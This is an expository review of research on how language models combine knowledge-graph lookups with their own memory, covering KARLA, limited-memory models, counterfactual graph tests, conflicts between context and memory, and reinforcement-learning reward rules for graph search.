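A model given graph facts in its prompt can ignore them, and even a strict prompt doesn't reliably prevent this. In KARLA, a system by Crespin and colleagues, the model instead learns to write a query at the point in a sentence where a fact belongs, and a program copies the graph's answer into the text. If the graph has no answer, the model continues from memory.

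*Barack's Wife Hillary* (2019) describes a language model that picks a relation and an entity from a graph as it writes. When it writes "published by", for example, it picks the fact (Super Mario Land, publisher, Nintendo). For KARLA, a later method, Crespin and colleagues added a similar ability to existing models by fine-tuning four sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters.

### One sentence from query to answer

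Suppose someone asks where the film director Giuseppe Tornatore was born. A program first matches the name to an entry in the knowledge graph and adds a short description of the entry to the prompt.

The model writes "Giuseppe Tornatore was born in" and then, instead of a place, a special token for the relation "birthplace". It then writes the subject, Giuseppe Tornatore, between two markers. The program pauses the model and searches the graph for a triple with that subject and relation. It finds Bagheria and adds the name to the text, again with a short description. The model resumes writing and might add that Bagheria is a small town in Sicily.

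If the graph has no matching triple, the program adds a failure token and the model completes the sentence itself. If the graph has several matching triples, the program picks one at random. Random choice works for a biography that mentions one of a director's awards, but not for a question that asks for all of them.

Each relation has its own token, with 99 for the general graph YAGO and 18 for the medical graph PrimeKG, so the model can't look up a relation that isn't on the list. Crespin and colleagues also tried having the model write relations in ordinary words. In that version, 4 to 11 percent of its lookups on PopQA used a relation that didn't exist, but accuracy changed by less than 3 points.

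### Training text written from the graph

To learn this, the model needs text with queries in the right places. Crespin and colleagues generated this text from the graph, because adding queries to existing articles would mean finding every fact in them, and some relations rarely appear in prose. A program picks the relation it has used least, a random entity that has this relation, and up to six of the entity's other relations. It repeats this until it has used every relation at least 1,000 times. GPT-5 mini turns each set of triples into a short encyclopedia-style paragraph and tags the facts, and the program checks that the tags match the triples.

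For YAGO this produced 36,929 paragraphs, which cover a tiny part of the graph's 109 million facts. That is enough because the model only has to learn how to write queries. With 100 examples per relation, it almost never wrote a correct query, but with 1,000, the 4-billion-parameter model got both the subject and the relation right 91 percent of the time on entities that weren't in the training text.

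The training also discourages the model from memorizing the returned facts. Language models normally learn by minimising a loss, which is high when the model gives a low probability to the token that comes next. KARLA's loss is

*L* = −Σ *m*ₜ ln *p*(*x*ₜ | earlier tokens)

where *x*ₜ is the token at position *t*. The mask *m*ₜ is 0 for text that the program copied from the graph and 1 for everything else. Suppose the model gives "Bagheria" a probability of 0.01, treating the name as one token. Ordinary training would add −ln 0.01, or about 4.6, to the loss and adjust the weights to make the name more likely next time. Here the mask multiplies that term by zero, so the model isn't penalised for not knowing where Tornatore was born. It still has to get the query and the surrounding words right.

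### Training for failed lookups

Crespin and colleagues replaced the graph's answer with the failure token in a random 10 percent of training lookups, to teach the model to continue from memory. They don't specify what text follows the token, but for the model to learn to supply the fact, the true answer presumably has to come next as ordinary text that counts toward the loss.

If so, these examples teach the model to answer whether or not it knows the answer. Many of the entities must be obscure, since the program picks them at random from a graph of 49 million, and for those the model would be practising guessing. The training as described never has the model write that it doesn't know.

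### What the PopQA scores show about fallback

The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 1,399 PopQA questions about obscure subjects. For the "facts in prompt" column, the untrained model received all the triples one hop from the subject.

| Model size | Alone | Facts in prompt | KARLA | KARLA, no descriptions | KARLA, every lookup fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.37 | 54.45 | 78.56 | 55.97 | 17.73 |
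| 1.7 billion | 22.30 | 55.02 | 78.98 | 65.76 | 21.09 |
| 4 billion | 23.41 | 56.17 | 80.91 | 66.98 | 24.66 |
| 8 billion | 27.31 | 58.68 | 80.63 | 66.38 | 27.23 |

When every lookup fails, the 4-billion-parameter model scores 24.66 percent, compared with 23.41 percent before training. The difference is about 17 questions and could be chance. So the model can still answer after a failed lookup, and the training hasn't noticeably damaged its memory. Under Canedo's strict prompt, by contrast, models given no facts refused to answer and scored close to zero.

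But falling back only returns the model to its original accuracy, so three out of four answers are wrong. The program detects which lookups failed, so it could warn the reader about those answers. Crespin and colleagues also didn't train a version without the failure token, which leaves it unclear how much the token contributes.

For the 4-billion-parameter model, more than half of KARLA's lead over facts in the prompt depends on having a description of the subject. Without one, the score falls from 80.91 to 66.98. Descriptions help the model choose what to look up. It may know that Paris has a population, but not what to look up about 9-hydroxyrisperidone. A description could also give away an answer, such as someone's occupation, but this probably explains little of the gain, because the run with failing lookups should have had the same descriptions and still scored only 24.66.

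The rest of the lead may come partly from the training, because the comparison model wasn't trained to use graph facts or to follow instructions in general. The test also favours any method that uses the graph well, because PopQA's questions come from Wikidata, YAGO's main source.

KARLA and putting facts in the prompt perform about equally well on biographies. Crespin and colleagues report that KARLA is better here too, but their figures show this only for the 4-billion-parameter model, where Wikipedia supported 58.9 percent of KARLA's claims and 56.8 percent of those made with facts in the prompt. At the other three sizes, KARLA is behind by 0.1 to 1.8 points. Its biographies do contain more claims (about 41 compared with 33 at the 4-billion-parameter size).

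### Models with little memory to fall back on

KARLA starts from a model that has already learned many facts. *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2026) introduces models that learn to use lookups during pre-training. The aim is to keep facts out of the weights and in a database, where people can change or delete them.

GPT-4o first tagged the facts in a small set of documents. A smaller model trained on these examples then tagged the rest of the training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia. The tagged facts became a database of 54.6 million triples. As in KARLA, the loss excludes the returned values. But the relations are free text, and the database has 8.5 million different ones, so a program has to find the stored triple whose wording is closest to the query. If no triple is close enough, the program returns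 "unknown", a reply that Zhao and colleagues didn't train the model to handle.

Their 382-million-parameter Limited Memory model scored 50.8 percent on the same part of PopQA, compared with 22.7 percent for an ordinary model trained on the same text. (Crespin and colleagues' table lists this score under a different model.) KARLA's smallest version scores 78.56 percent with descriptions but 55.97 percent without them, only about 5 points above the Limited Memory model. Most of its advantage therefore seems to depend on the descriptions.

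The two approaches differ more when lookups are unavailable. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Co-LMLM*, a successor that uses a vector from inside the network as the query instead of text. The table compares the 382-million-parameter original with a 360-million-parameter successor. "Completion" means finishing an incomplete factual sentence.

| System and test | Ordinary model | With lookups | Lookups off |
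|---|---|---|---|
| Original, biographies | 14.0 | 31.9 | 12.8 |
| Original, completion | 52.0 | 58.1 | 38.5 |
| Co-LMLM, biographies | 10.0 | 34.2 | 18.7 |
| Co-LMLM, completion | 46.3 | 47.4 | 27.4 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 16.2 | 46.5 | 13.5 |

Without lookups, these models mostly do worse than ordinary ones, especially at completion. The exception is Co-LMLM on biographies. KARLA's fallback works better largely because Qwen3 had learned its facts before the fine-tuning began. Zhao and colleagues consider weak memory an advantage. They say a restaurant chain's customer service agent, for example, shouldn't be able to answer questions about prescription medicine.

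### When a failed lookup returns the wrong fact

Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, deleted facts from the database of a 382-million-parameter Limited Memory model and asked the model about them. With retrieval switched off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of 12,228 tests. Raeesi and Roed conclude that almost none of the deleted facts were in the weights.

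That may understate how much factual knowledge the model stores. With retrieval off, every lookup returned "unknown", and the model, trained to use whatever a lookup returns, may have repeated the word. The original model could still complete 38.5 percent of factual sentences with its database disabled, although those sentences may be easier to guess. If the model was repeating "unknown", it had no working fallback, which training with a failure token is meant to prevent.

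With retrieval on, the model still gave the deleted answer in 0.7 to 13.6 percent of cases, depending on the database, because a similar triple remained. After Raeesi and Roed deleted the fact that Washington, D.C. is the capital of the United States, the search found the "seat of government" triple and the model gave the right answer. In another database, the closest triple was about the country's largest city, and the model named New York City as the capital. The audit made such errors more likely because the program returned the closest triple even when its similarity was below the usual threshold.

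KARLA is less exposed to this problem because it needs an exact match on the relation and the matched entity. Still, the example shows that a search for a missing fact can return something plausible instead of an empty reply, in which case the model gets no signal to fall back.

### Counterfactual YAGO

Crespin and colleagues built Counterfactual YAGO to test whether KARLA follows a graph that contradicts its memory. They took 400 entities across four levels of Wikipedia popularity and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another entity of the same type. Bulgaria, for example, received Slovakia's facts, including its population of 5,449,270 and its former leader Eduard Heger. Swapping whole sets keeps the facts consistent with each other, so a country's population still fits its area.

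The test had 1,072 questions, and an answer counted as correct if it matched the altered graph. KARLA with 4 billion parameters scored 96.1 percent without further training, while the same base model with the altered facts in its prompt scored 87.3 percent. Crespin and colleagues also tried training ordinary models on the altered facts, which took hundreds of steps to reach acceptable accuracy.

| Popularity of the entity | KARLA | Facts in prompt |
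|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 97.3 | 89.1 |
| Second quarter | 95.9 | 93.2 |
| Third quarter | 95.6 | 92.3 |
| Highest quarter | 95.6 | 77.8 |

With facts in the prompt, accuracy drops sharply for the most popular entities. Crespin and colleagues attribute this to the model's memory, since a model is probably most certain about famous subjects. In one example that supports this explanation, the model was asked what people from Bulgaria are called and answered "Bulgarians", although the prompt gave the altered value "Slūfākiyyūn", apparently an Arabic word for Slovaks in Latin letters. But the model may have rejected that value because it looked odd, since Dell'Oro's results suggest that models often reject odd-looking names whether or not they know the right one.

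Other explanations are possible. Popular entities tend to have more triples, so their prompts were probably longer and more cluttered. The prompt about Bulgaria also included the slogan "Travel in Slovakia - Good idea", so a model with knowledge of both countries could detect that something was wrong. Popularity alone can't explain the results, because accuracy was lower for the least popular entities than for the middle two groups.

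The model sometimes ignored the prompt and still gave a wrong answer. For example, it said Bulgaria was created on 1 January 1946, which is neither the date in the altered graph (1 January 1993) nor the real date.

KARLA avoids most of this because the program inserts the value directly, so the model can't replace it with one from memory. Most of its remaining errors came from choosing the wrong relation or matching the wrong entity.

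### No training in rejecting a false fact

The same 96.1 percent shows how readily KARLA would repeat an error. Answers in this test counted as correct when they matched the altered graph, including its claim that Eduard Heger leads Bulgaria. If the graph is wrong where the model's memory is right, KARLA will usually write the false value, so *h* in the net-gain condition would be close to 1 for those questions. The model with facts in its prompt departed from them most often on famous subjects, where memory is most likely to be right, so it might do better than KARLA when a graph has real errors.

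The training doesn't teach the model to reject a returned fact, because GPT-5 mini wrote each paragraph from the graph's answer, so the two always agree. Adding false answers to the training text might help the model reject errors that clash with something it knows or with other facts in the graph, but it wouldn't help with a mistyped drug dose that looks like an update. KARLA does make errors easier to trace, since an editor can find the triple behind a false statement. Correcting that triple changes later answers immediately.

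The model learns when to look a fact up only to a limited extent. The training text includes a lookup for Tornatore's birthplace whether or not the model could answer from memory, so the model doesn't learn to judge when its memory is enough. GPT-5 mini was also told to add general knowledge to the YAGO paragraphs and leave it untagged. The model therefore learns to state some facts without a lookup, and its text can mix facts from the graph with facts from memory. In the YAGO test paragraphs, 22 percent of the tokens came from the graph.

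Feldman and colleagues found that their model also didn't always look things up when it should. Forcing a lookup before each answer raised its scores by up to 9.3 points. Even so, most of its errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong fact, and fewer came from not looking anything up.

### Random failures and real gaps

Lookups in KARLA's training fail at random, regardless of how obscure the entity is. In a real graph, gaps are probably more common for obscure entities, which the model is also less likely to remember. If a fifth of the PopQA lookups failed at random, accuracy should fall from 81 to about 70 percent, because the model would still answer about a quarter of the affected questions correctly. If the gaps were mostly in subjects the model knew least about, it would answer fewer of the affected questions correctly.

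In training, the failed lookups also follow correct queries. In use, a lookup can fail because the model chose the wrong relation or the program matched the wrong entity, even though the graph contains the answer. The model should then try another query, but it has only been trained to continue from memory.

### Fixed relations, ambiguous names and single hops

The list of relations is fixed during training. An editor can add a new person or birthplace to the graph at any time, but a new kind of relation needs more training. If a hospital started recording a new type of drug interaction, for example, it would have to train the model further before the model could look it up.

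KARLA also depends on matching names to the right entities. If the program picks the wrong person with the same name, it can return a fact about someone else, and no failure token appears. PopQA hardly tests this matching, because Crespin and colleagues replaced its ambiguous names with full Wikipedia titles. With those titles, switching to a simpler matching method changed accuracy by only about a point. Crespin and colleagues expect matching to matter much more in practice.

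Finally, each lookup covers a single hop. To find the time zone of Apple's headquarters, the model would have to look up where the headquarters is, get Cupertino, and then use Cupertino as the subject of a second query. The format doesn't rule this out, since the first answer is already in the text, but Crespin and colleagues leave multi-hop questions to future work.

A failure partway through such a chain would need a more careful response than a single failure token allows. *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that handles failures with fixed rules instead. If the main chain of relations succeeds but a further condition can't be checked in the graph, the system keeps the candidates it found and has the model filter them from memory. The model answers entirely from memory only if the main chain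 fails.

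## Accepting one new fact while keeping the rest

Suppose Marta has moved from Sweden to Portugal, and an editor updates the knowledge graph. Someone then asks for the capital of the country where Marta lives. The retriever supplies one triple, (Marta, country of residence, Portugal), and Lisbon does not appear in the prompt.

To reach Lisbon, the model has to take Marta's country of residence from the prompt and that country's capital from memory. With the prompt alone, it can get only as far as Portugal, where Canedo's strict prompt would require it to stop. A model that uses only its memory answers "Stockholm" if it learned about Marta in training, and otherwise has no basis for an answer. The model also has to apply the change only to Marta. If her brother still lives in Sweden, the answer for him is still Stockholm.

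Tests of knowledge conflict usually don't measure whether a model can accept one new fact while keeping the rest of what it knows. The altered graphs in "Graphs that contradict the model" contain the whole answer, and the clinical experiments used separate questions for known and invented facts.

### Four relations between context and memory

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Interplay between Parametric and Contextual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, built a test called EchoQA that includes such questions. They ran it on o1-preview, GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, two sizes of Llama 3.1 and Qwen2-7B. They first asked each model about single facts and kept the ones it got right. Then they wrote contexts that relate to a known fact in one of four ways:

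- A supportive context repeats the fact.
- A complementary context adds a new fact to combine with it. If the model knows that the Earth is spherical, the context might state that Z-man was born on Earth, and the question asks for the shape of Z-man's home planet.
- A conflicting context contradicts the fact.
- An irrelevant context has no bearing on the question.

Except in the conflicting case, the options are the right answer, a wrong answer of the same type and "unknown". The unknown ratio is the share of questions on which the model picks "unknown". Since the model supposedly contains the fact needed to answer, a high ratio suggests that it isn't using that fact.

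The table gives the unknown ratio, in percent, for complementary questions about invented species.

| Model | No context | Context, neutral prompt | Context, "trust yourself" prompt | All facts in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 66 | 46 | 35 | 21 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 60 | 27 | 8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 46 | 76 | 68 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 63 | 24 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 59 | 34 | 13 |
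| Qwen2-7B | 40 | 81 | 74 | 29 |

Even the neutral prompt told the models to combine the context with their own knowledge, yet five of the six chose "unknown" on well over half of the questions. When the prompt also supplied the fact they were meant to remember, that share dropped sharply for every model. Cheng and colleagues report that every model disregarded its own knowledge on more than 60 percent of the scientific questions. But o1 chose "unknown" only 46 percent of the time, so that figure presumably includes wrong answers, which can have causes other than disregarded knowledge.

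They also stress that adding context made most models less certain than they were without it. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because nobody can know the properties of an invented species without being told about it, so "unknown" is the sensible reply when there is no context. The models that did answer were often guessing from the name, assuming that a "dogcat" resembles dogs and cats. Context seems to have made Llama 70B stop guessing rather than forget what it knew. The last column of the table is a better baseline than the first.

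Cheng and colleagues read 200 answers that Llama 70B got wrong with context, all to questions it had answered correctly without it. In 93.5 percent of them, the model relied on the context and the answer options, and even wrote that it had too little information. The sample included only wrong answers, so this figure doesn't measure how often the model fails.

The facts labeled "known" also probably include some lucky guesses, because a model that avoids answering "unknown" has an even chance of picking the correct answer from the two remaining options.

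The irrelevant contexts give cleaner evidence, because the model only has to repeat one fact. With one to four unrelated documents in the prompt, GPT-4o chose "unknown" on 50 percent of the questions drawn from PopQA, Qwen2-7B on 81 percent, and o1 on 6 percent. Lucky guesses can't plausibly explain most of these "unknown" answers, because every model chose "unknown" less than 5 percent of the time when Cheng and colleagues told it to write out what it knew before answering.

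### The effect of telling a model to trust itself

For complementary questions, the "trust yourself" prompt states that the supplied information is not sufficient and that the model should add its own knowledge. This cut the unknown ratio by more than half for GPT-4o and Llama 70B but had little effect on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2-7B. A lower ratio doesn't prove better recall, since a model told that the context is insufficient may just guess more. Accuracy also improved, but it stayed well below what the models reached with all the facts in the prompt.

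The prompt also includes the information that the context is incomplete, which a real system would have to find out. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the prompt impractical.

There is a further problem when the context contains an update. For conflicting contexts, the researchers used the memorization ratio:

answers from memory / (answers from memory + answers from the context)

Under the neutral prompt, few models except o1 exceeded 10 percent. Telling them to trust their own knowledge when it conflicted with the context roughly doubled the ratio. That would help if the context were false, but in Marta's case it would make "Stockholm" more likely. The model has to trust its memory about the capital but not about the residence, and a general instruction to trust memory doesn't distinguish between them.

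The models were somewhat better at filling gaps than at resisting false additions. When a species profile left out a property, they supplied it from memory in up to 60 percent of cases under the neutral prompt. When the profile added a new property to a familiar species, the rate at which they stuck to memory was mostly below 10 percent. Cheng and colleagues class both as conflicts, but an omission, which is what an incomplete graph produces, doesn't contradict the model's memory.

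Some failures occur because linking facts is hard when a model has to answer immediately, not because the context crowds out memory. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish et al., 2026) tested three open models on chains of Wikidata facts with written reasoning switched off. On two-hop questions, the models scored 100 percent when both facts were in the prompt and 37 to 64 percent when both had to come from memory, although they knew each fact separately. The experiment did not test questions with one fact in the prompt and the other in memory. Still, the results suggest that retrieving the second fact too, such as (Portugal, capital, Lisbon), is an easy precaution when the graph contains it, even if the model surely knows it.

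### Changing one link in a known graph

In *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025) asked models to reason as if one fact were different. For example, they ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. The model has to drop the fact that Paris is in France but keep the fact that the tower is in Paris.

They began with yes-or-no questions about causes, on which random guessing would score 50 percent. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 with reasoning, and a version of GPT-4o that they had fine-tuned on 160 worked examples.

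| Premise in the prompt | Example | Accuracy without fine-tuning | Fine-tuned GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with memory | Heavy rain causes flooding | 90 to 100% | in the same range |
| Adds something new | Heavy rain makes Timmy eat vegetables | 60 to 75% | about 90% |
| Contradicts memory | Heavy rain makes deserts expand | near 50% | slightly better |
| Irrelevant | Fatty food causes heart attacks | high, with GPT-5 almost perfect | better than GPT-4o without it |

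The questions in the contradictory cases are debatable, so what looks like a complete failure may partly be disagreement with the answer key. In one case, the model is given the premise that heavy rain makes deserts expand and has to judge whether heavy rain promotes cactus growth. The expected answer is evidently yes, because cacti grow in deserts. But a model could reasonably object that heavy rain is bad for cacti whatever happens to the desert, and the prompt included an invitation to "extrapolate beyond the given context".

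Another drawback of production models for this kind of study is that nobody knows exactly what they have learned. Yamin and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch on a random graph in which each entity and relation is a single token. The training data contained every triple in the graph and some of the two-hop conclusions that follow from them. Training continued until the models could also derive two-hop conclusions that weren't in the data. The researchers then knew which facts each model had stored and that it could combine them.

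They then fine-tuned the models on two-hop questions that came with one changed triple. The starting entities came from a fifth of the graph, and the questions were split equally among three cases:

- The change affects the first hop, as in Marta's move. The model has to take the new link from the prompt and the next one from memory.
- The change affects the second hop, as in the Eiffel Tower question. The model has to recall that the tower is in Paris before it can tell that the premise matters, but the answer, Italy, is already in the prompt.
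- The change has nothing to do with the question, as when New York moves to Canada and the question is still about the Eiffel Tower.

### A shortcut in place of the skill

The fine-tuned models soon learned to repeat the entity in the changed triple. This is always right when the change affects the second hop, so accuracy on those questions rose quickly without the models having to recall anything about the tower. With longer training, they learned to combine the two sources in some cases. But they never did well when the change was irrelevant, even though such questions made up a third of the training data. They had learned to use the new fact but not to recognize when it applied. A model like this might correctly name the capital of Marta's country, then wrongly say that her brother lives in Portugal too.

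Yamin and colleagues write that the fine-tuning often degrades the models' stored facts, but their evidence doesn't establish this. The poor scores on irrelevant changes show that the models failed to use their stored facts while a changed triple was in the prompt, but the facts may still have been intact. The paper doesn't report testing this by asking the fine-tuned models the original questions with no changed triple.

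The paper does include a control, in which the researchers fine-tuned a model to write out the intermediate steps of ordinary two-hop questions. The model scored 100 percent, so fine-tuning alone doesn't erase what it knows. But this task has the model practice recalling true facts, while the other rewards answers that contradict them, so the contradictory training may still have done some harm.

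New facts in a prompt can interfere with old ones even though the model's weights don't change. *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) describes a method that puts updated facts and worked examples into the prompt, and finds that answers about unchanged facts get worse. Removing this material from the prompt ends the interference, whereas damage to the weights would remain.

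In the synthetic graph, accuracy depended heavily on when the network was trained on questions with changed triples. When Yamin and colleagues mixed these questions into the original training, accuracy approached 100 percent even on the worst of the three cases. Marking the questions with a special token made learning faster. So a small network can learn to apply a change selectively, at least over two hops and with unambiguous names. Whether this would work for a large model trained on ordinary text is unknown.

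The small models relied too much on the prompt, while the production models had most trouble when the prompt contradicted their memory. Yamin and colleagues suspect that companies train their models to stick to true statements, which is plausible but untested. Their result also seems to conflict with EchoQA, where models readily abandoned their own knowledge, but the tasks differ. A model can copy a conflicting answer from an EchoQA context, whereas in the causal questions it has to work out what follows from the premise.

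Newer models still sometimes drift from a premise. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) gave six models 220 open-ended questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. The best model, GPT-5.5, scored 65 out of 100. Among its weak answers, 14.5 percent drifted from the premise, compared with 30 to 39 percent for the other five models. For every model, missing steps between cause and effect were more common than drift. GPT-5.4 did the scoring and the questions have no single right answer, so these figures are weak evidence about stored facts.

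### Teaching the two skills separately

EchoQA's lead author later tried to train the missing skill in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (Cheng, Yin and colleagues, 2025). The team wrote biographies of invented people and trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on some of them so that it would memorize those facts. Other facts appeared only in the prompt. A typical question asks for the occupation of the business partner of a magazine's new chief editor. The prompt names the editor, and the model has to remember who the partner is.

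The table shows the percentage of correct answers on questions that need both sources. "New relations" means that the question includes at least one relation that never appeared in a training question. Reinforcement learning has the model try out answers and rewards the correct ones, while ordinary fine-tuning trains it to imitate answers written in advance.

| Training | Familiar chains of relations | New relations |
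|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on questions that need both sources | 90 | 18 |
| Fine-tuning on memory questions and context questions separately | 35 | 24 |
| Separate fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning on questions that need both | 73 | 51 |
| Fine-tuning on all three kinds of question together | 80 | 43 |

Fine-tuning directly on the combined questions mostly taught the model particular chains. This resembles the shortcut in the synthetic graph, since the training score was high and the skill didn't carry over. Cheng and colleagues recommend the method in the third row and argue that reinforcement learning creates the new skill. But in the last row, which comes from their appendix, ordinary fine-tuning produces most of the same improvement. Practising each source separately seems to account for much of the gain.

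The remaining errors also began at different steps. After separate fine-tuning, 86 percent of the persistent errors began at a step that used the context. After reinforcement learning, 70 percent began at a step that used memory, usually near the end of the chain. The model had become better at combining the two sources, and its remaining errors came mostly from failing to recall the fact.

### Altered tables, texts and graphs

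In *Counterfactual Benchmarking and Training for Factuality Consistency and Order-Robust Grounded Reasoning*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow changed facts across several kinds of source. Their test, TKFQA, has 10,130 questions, each with a table, a text and a piece of a knowledge graph that together run to about 8,300 tokens. A program changes one entity in each source. For example, the table might make London the capital of France, the text might place London in the USA, and the graph would contain an altered fact about the USA. The model has to follow the altered facts from one source to the next.

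The TKFQA prompt contains everything the model needs and instructs it not to use outside knowledge. TKFQA therefore tests whether a model accepts new facts, but not whether it can combine them with facts it already knows.

DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave the right answer 85 percent of the time and GPT-5 77 percent. Their reasoning chains scored lower, at 65 and 53 percent. Chu and colleagues conclude that right answers often rest on faulty reasoning, but their own example casts doubt on the chain score. Asked about the winner of an Olympic event, DeepSeek found the right event, winner and final answer, yet its chain was marked wrong because it listed an athlete from the table, rather than the event, as the entity for the first step.

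The example is also flawed because the question describes the winner as representing the United States and then asks which country he competed for. The altered graph gives Saint Lucia, which is the expected answer. GPT-5 wrote that the graph gave the United States, an answer it could have taken from its memory or from the question.

Errors on altered facts don't show that a model fell back on its memory. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) replaced the names, dates and numbers in 100 Wikipedia introductions with invented ones. All nine models tested got worse at reasoning questions whose answers had changed, but rarely gave the original answer. Unfamiliar material may just be harder to reason about. TKFQA has no unaltered version for comparison, so its results can't show whether errors come from that difficulty, the length of the prompt or reliance on memory.

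### What the training improves and what nobody checked

The training method, ORLF (Order-Robust Latent Fusion), is meant to stop the order of the sources from affecting the answer. Without training, Qwen3-8B's accuracy ranged from 45 to 54 percent depending on whether the table, the text or the graph came first. ORLF changes how the model reads them:

- It restarts the position numbers for each source, so none of them counts as the first.
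- It prevents words in one source from drawing on words in another.
- It adds 16 trainable vectors to each source, which collect information from that source and exchange it with the vectors of the others.
- It gives those vectors a learned signal about how the sources connect, for example from table to text to graph.

The original weights stay frozen. Training adjusts only these additions and a small set of extra weights called LoRA adapters. The table compares ORLF with the better of two existing methods that also train adapters on TKFQA.

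| Model | Answers, untrained | Answers, best existing method | Answers, ORLF | Chains, best existing method | Chains, ORLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 | 87.9 | 90.7 | 79.4 | 83.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 44.5 | 87.3 | 90.8 | 79.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.6 | 94.7 | 96.2 | 86.2 | 89.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.0 | 96.2 | 96.0 | 87.5 | 89.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from simply training on TKFQA. ORLF adds an average of 1.9 points for answers and 3.5 for chains, which the paper reports as relative gains of 2.15 and 4.29 percent. ORLF also makes the order of the sources almost irrelevant, but one existing method had nearly achieved that already.

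After training, a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 96 percent, compared with 85 percent for o3. It probably doesn't reason better than o3 in general. The same program built the training and test questions, which all follow a chain through three sources in one of two directions. A model can learn that pattern, much as the small models learned to copy the changed entity. Chu and colleagues didn't test the trained models on any other question set.

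They also didn't check accuracy on ordinary facts, so the effect on the models' memory is unknown. The original weights are frozen, so removing the additions would restore the old model. The concern is how the model behaves while the additions are in place, because every training answer follows the prompt and the model never practises supplying a missing capital from memory or rejecting a wrong triple. Asking it PopQA questions without context, before and after training, would show any loss of recall. Questions like the one about Marta would then test whether it can still use what it recalls.

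## Reinforcement learning and the decision to query the graph

KARLA learned by imitation to look facts up, so its training did not include judging whether a lookup was needed. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own attempts, could in principle teach that judgement, but the result depends on the scoring rule. For example, a rule that rewards searching the graph may teach the model to search even when it could answer correctly without searching.

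### How GRPO uses a group of attempts

The three main systems in this section use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness so that the attempts differ, and each attempt *i* gets a reward *R*ᵢ. The program then computes the attempt's advantage:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

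Training adjusts the weights to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. GRPO also limits how far each step can move the model and usually penalises drift from the starting model.

Wang and Yu (2026), in *KG-Reasoner*, add up three rewards:

- min(0.5*n*, 0.8) for *n* searches of the graph, which gives 0.5 for the first search, 0.3 for the second and nothing for any others
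- 0.5 for following the required format
- 1 for a right answer.

Suppose the model makes four attempts at a question, all in the right format.

| Attempt | Search | Format | Answer | Total | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, from memory | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.69 |
| Right, after one search | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 | +0.57 |
| Right, after two searches | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1 | 2.3 | +1.33 |
| Wrong, after two searches | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.3 | −1.20 |

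The average reward is 1.775 and the standard deviation is 0.396. The right answer from memory falls below the average, so training discourages it. The real rule may penalize this answer more, because the required format includes markers for a search. If an attempt without a search loses the format reward, the right answer from memory scores 1.0, less than the wrong answer after two searches.

When every attempt in a group gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. If the reward depended only on the answer, this would happen on every question the model always gets right. With the search bonus, right answers can still get different rewards. Suppose all four attempts are right, three after two searches and one from memory. The rewards are 2.3, 2.3, 2.3 and 1.5, and the attempt from memory has an advantage of −1.73. If the reward depended only on the answer, a wrong answer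 among three right ones would get the same advantage, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. So the bonus can have as strong an effect on easy questions as a right answer, even though it is worth less.

### Three reward rules

*KG-Hopper* (Wang and Yu, 2026), which came out a month before KG-Reasoner, uses the same three rewards and adds a fourth. For the fourth, another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, rates the reasoning between 0 and 1. KG-Hopper also explicitly lets the model use its own knowledge when the graph lacks a fact.

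*Plan Then Retrieve* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes Graph-RFT, which can search the web as well as the graph. It has separate rewards for finding the answer in each source, and a penalty meant to keep the model from searching the web when the graph would have been enough.

The table shows hit rates in percent. The last two rows show how many points each system lost when a retrieval reward was removed.

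| | KG-Reasoner | KG-Hopper | Graph-RFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Qwen3, 30 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion |
| Worked examples before reinforcement learning | 500 | 500 | 4,862 |
| Attempts per question | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| CWQ, full graph | 78.1 | 61.1 | 80.7 |
| WebQSP, full graph | 93.2 | 83.2 | 90.6 |
| CWQ, 40% of needed triples removed | not reported | not reported | 67.2 |
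| WebQSP, 40% of needed triples removed | not reported | not reported | 86.3 |
| Loss without retrieval reward, CWQ | 2.7 | 0.3 | 0.9 (web), 1.4 (graph) |
| Loss without retrieval reward, WebQSP | 2.5 | 0.8 | 2.8 (web), 3.6 (graph) |

KG-Reasoner and KG-Hopper were each trained by reinforcement learning on 2,000 questions from eight question sets. KG-Hopper's results suggest that this training improves accuracy a good deal over ordinary fine-tuning. On CWQ, its base model scored 31 percent alone, 45 percent with graph facts but no training, 52 percent after ordinary fine-tuning and 61 percent after reinforcement learning.

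### What the search bonus teaches

The bonus depends only on the number of searches, not on what they return. A model that searches, finds nothing and then answers correctly from memory still earns it. So the bonus discourages answering before searching, but not falling back on memory afterward. If the model chose well between search results and its memory, the extra searches would only take time. The danger is that a search may return something false or irrelevant that the model wouldn't otherwise have seen.

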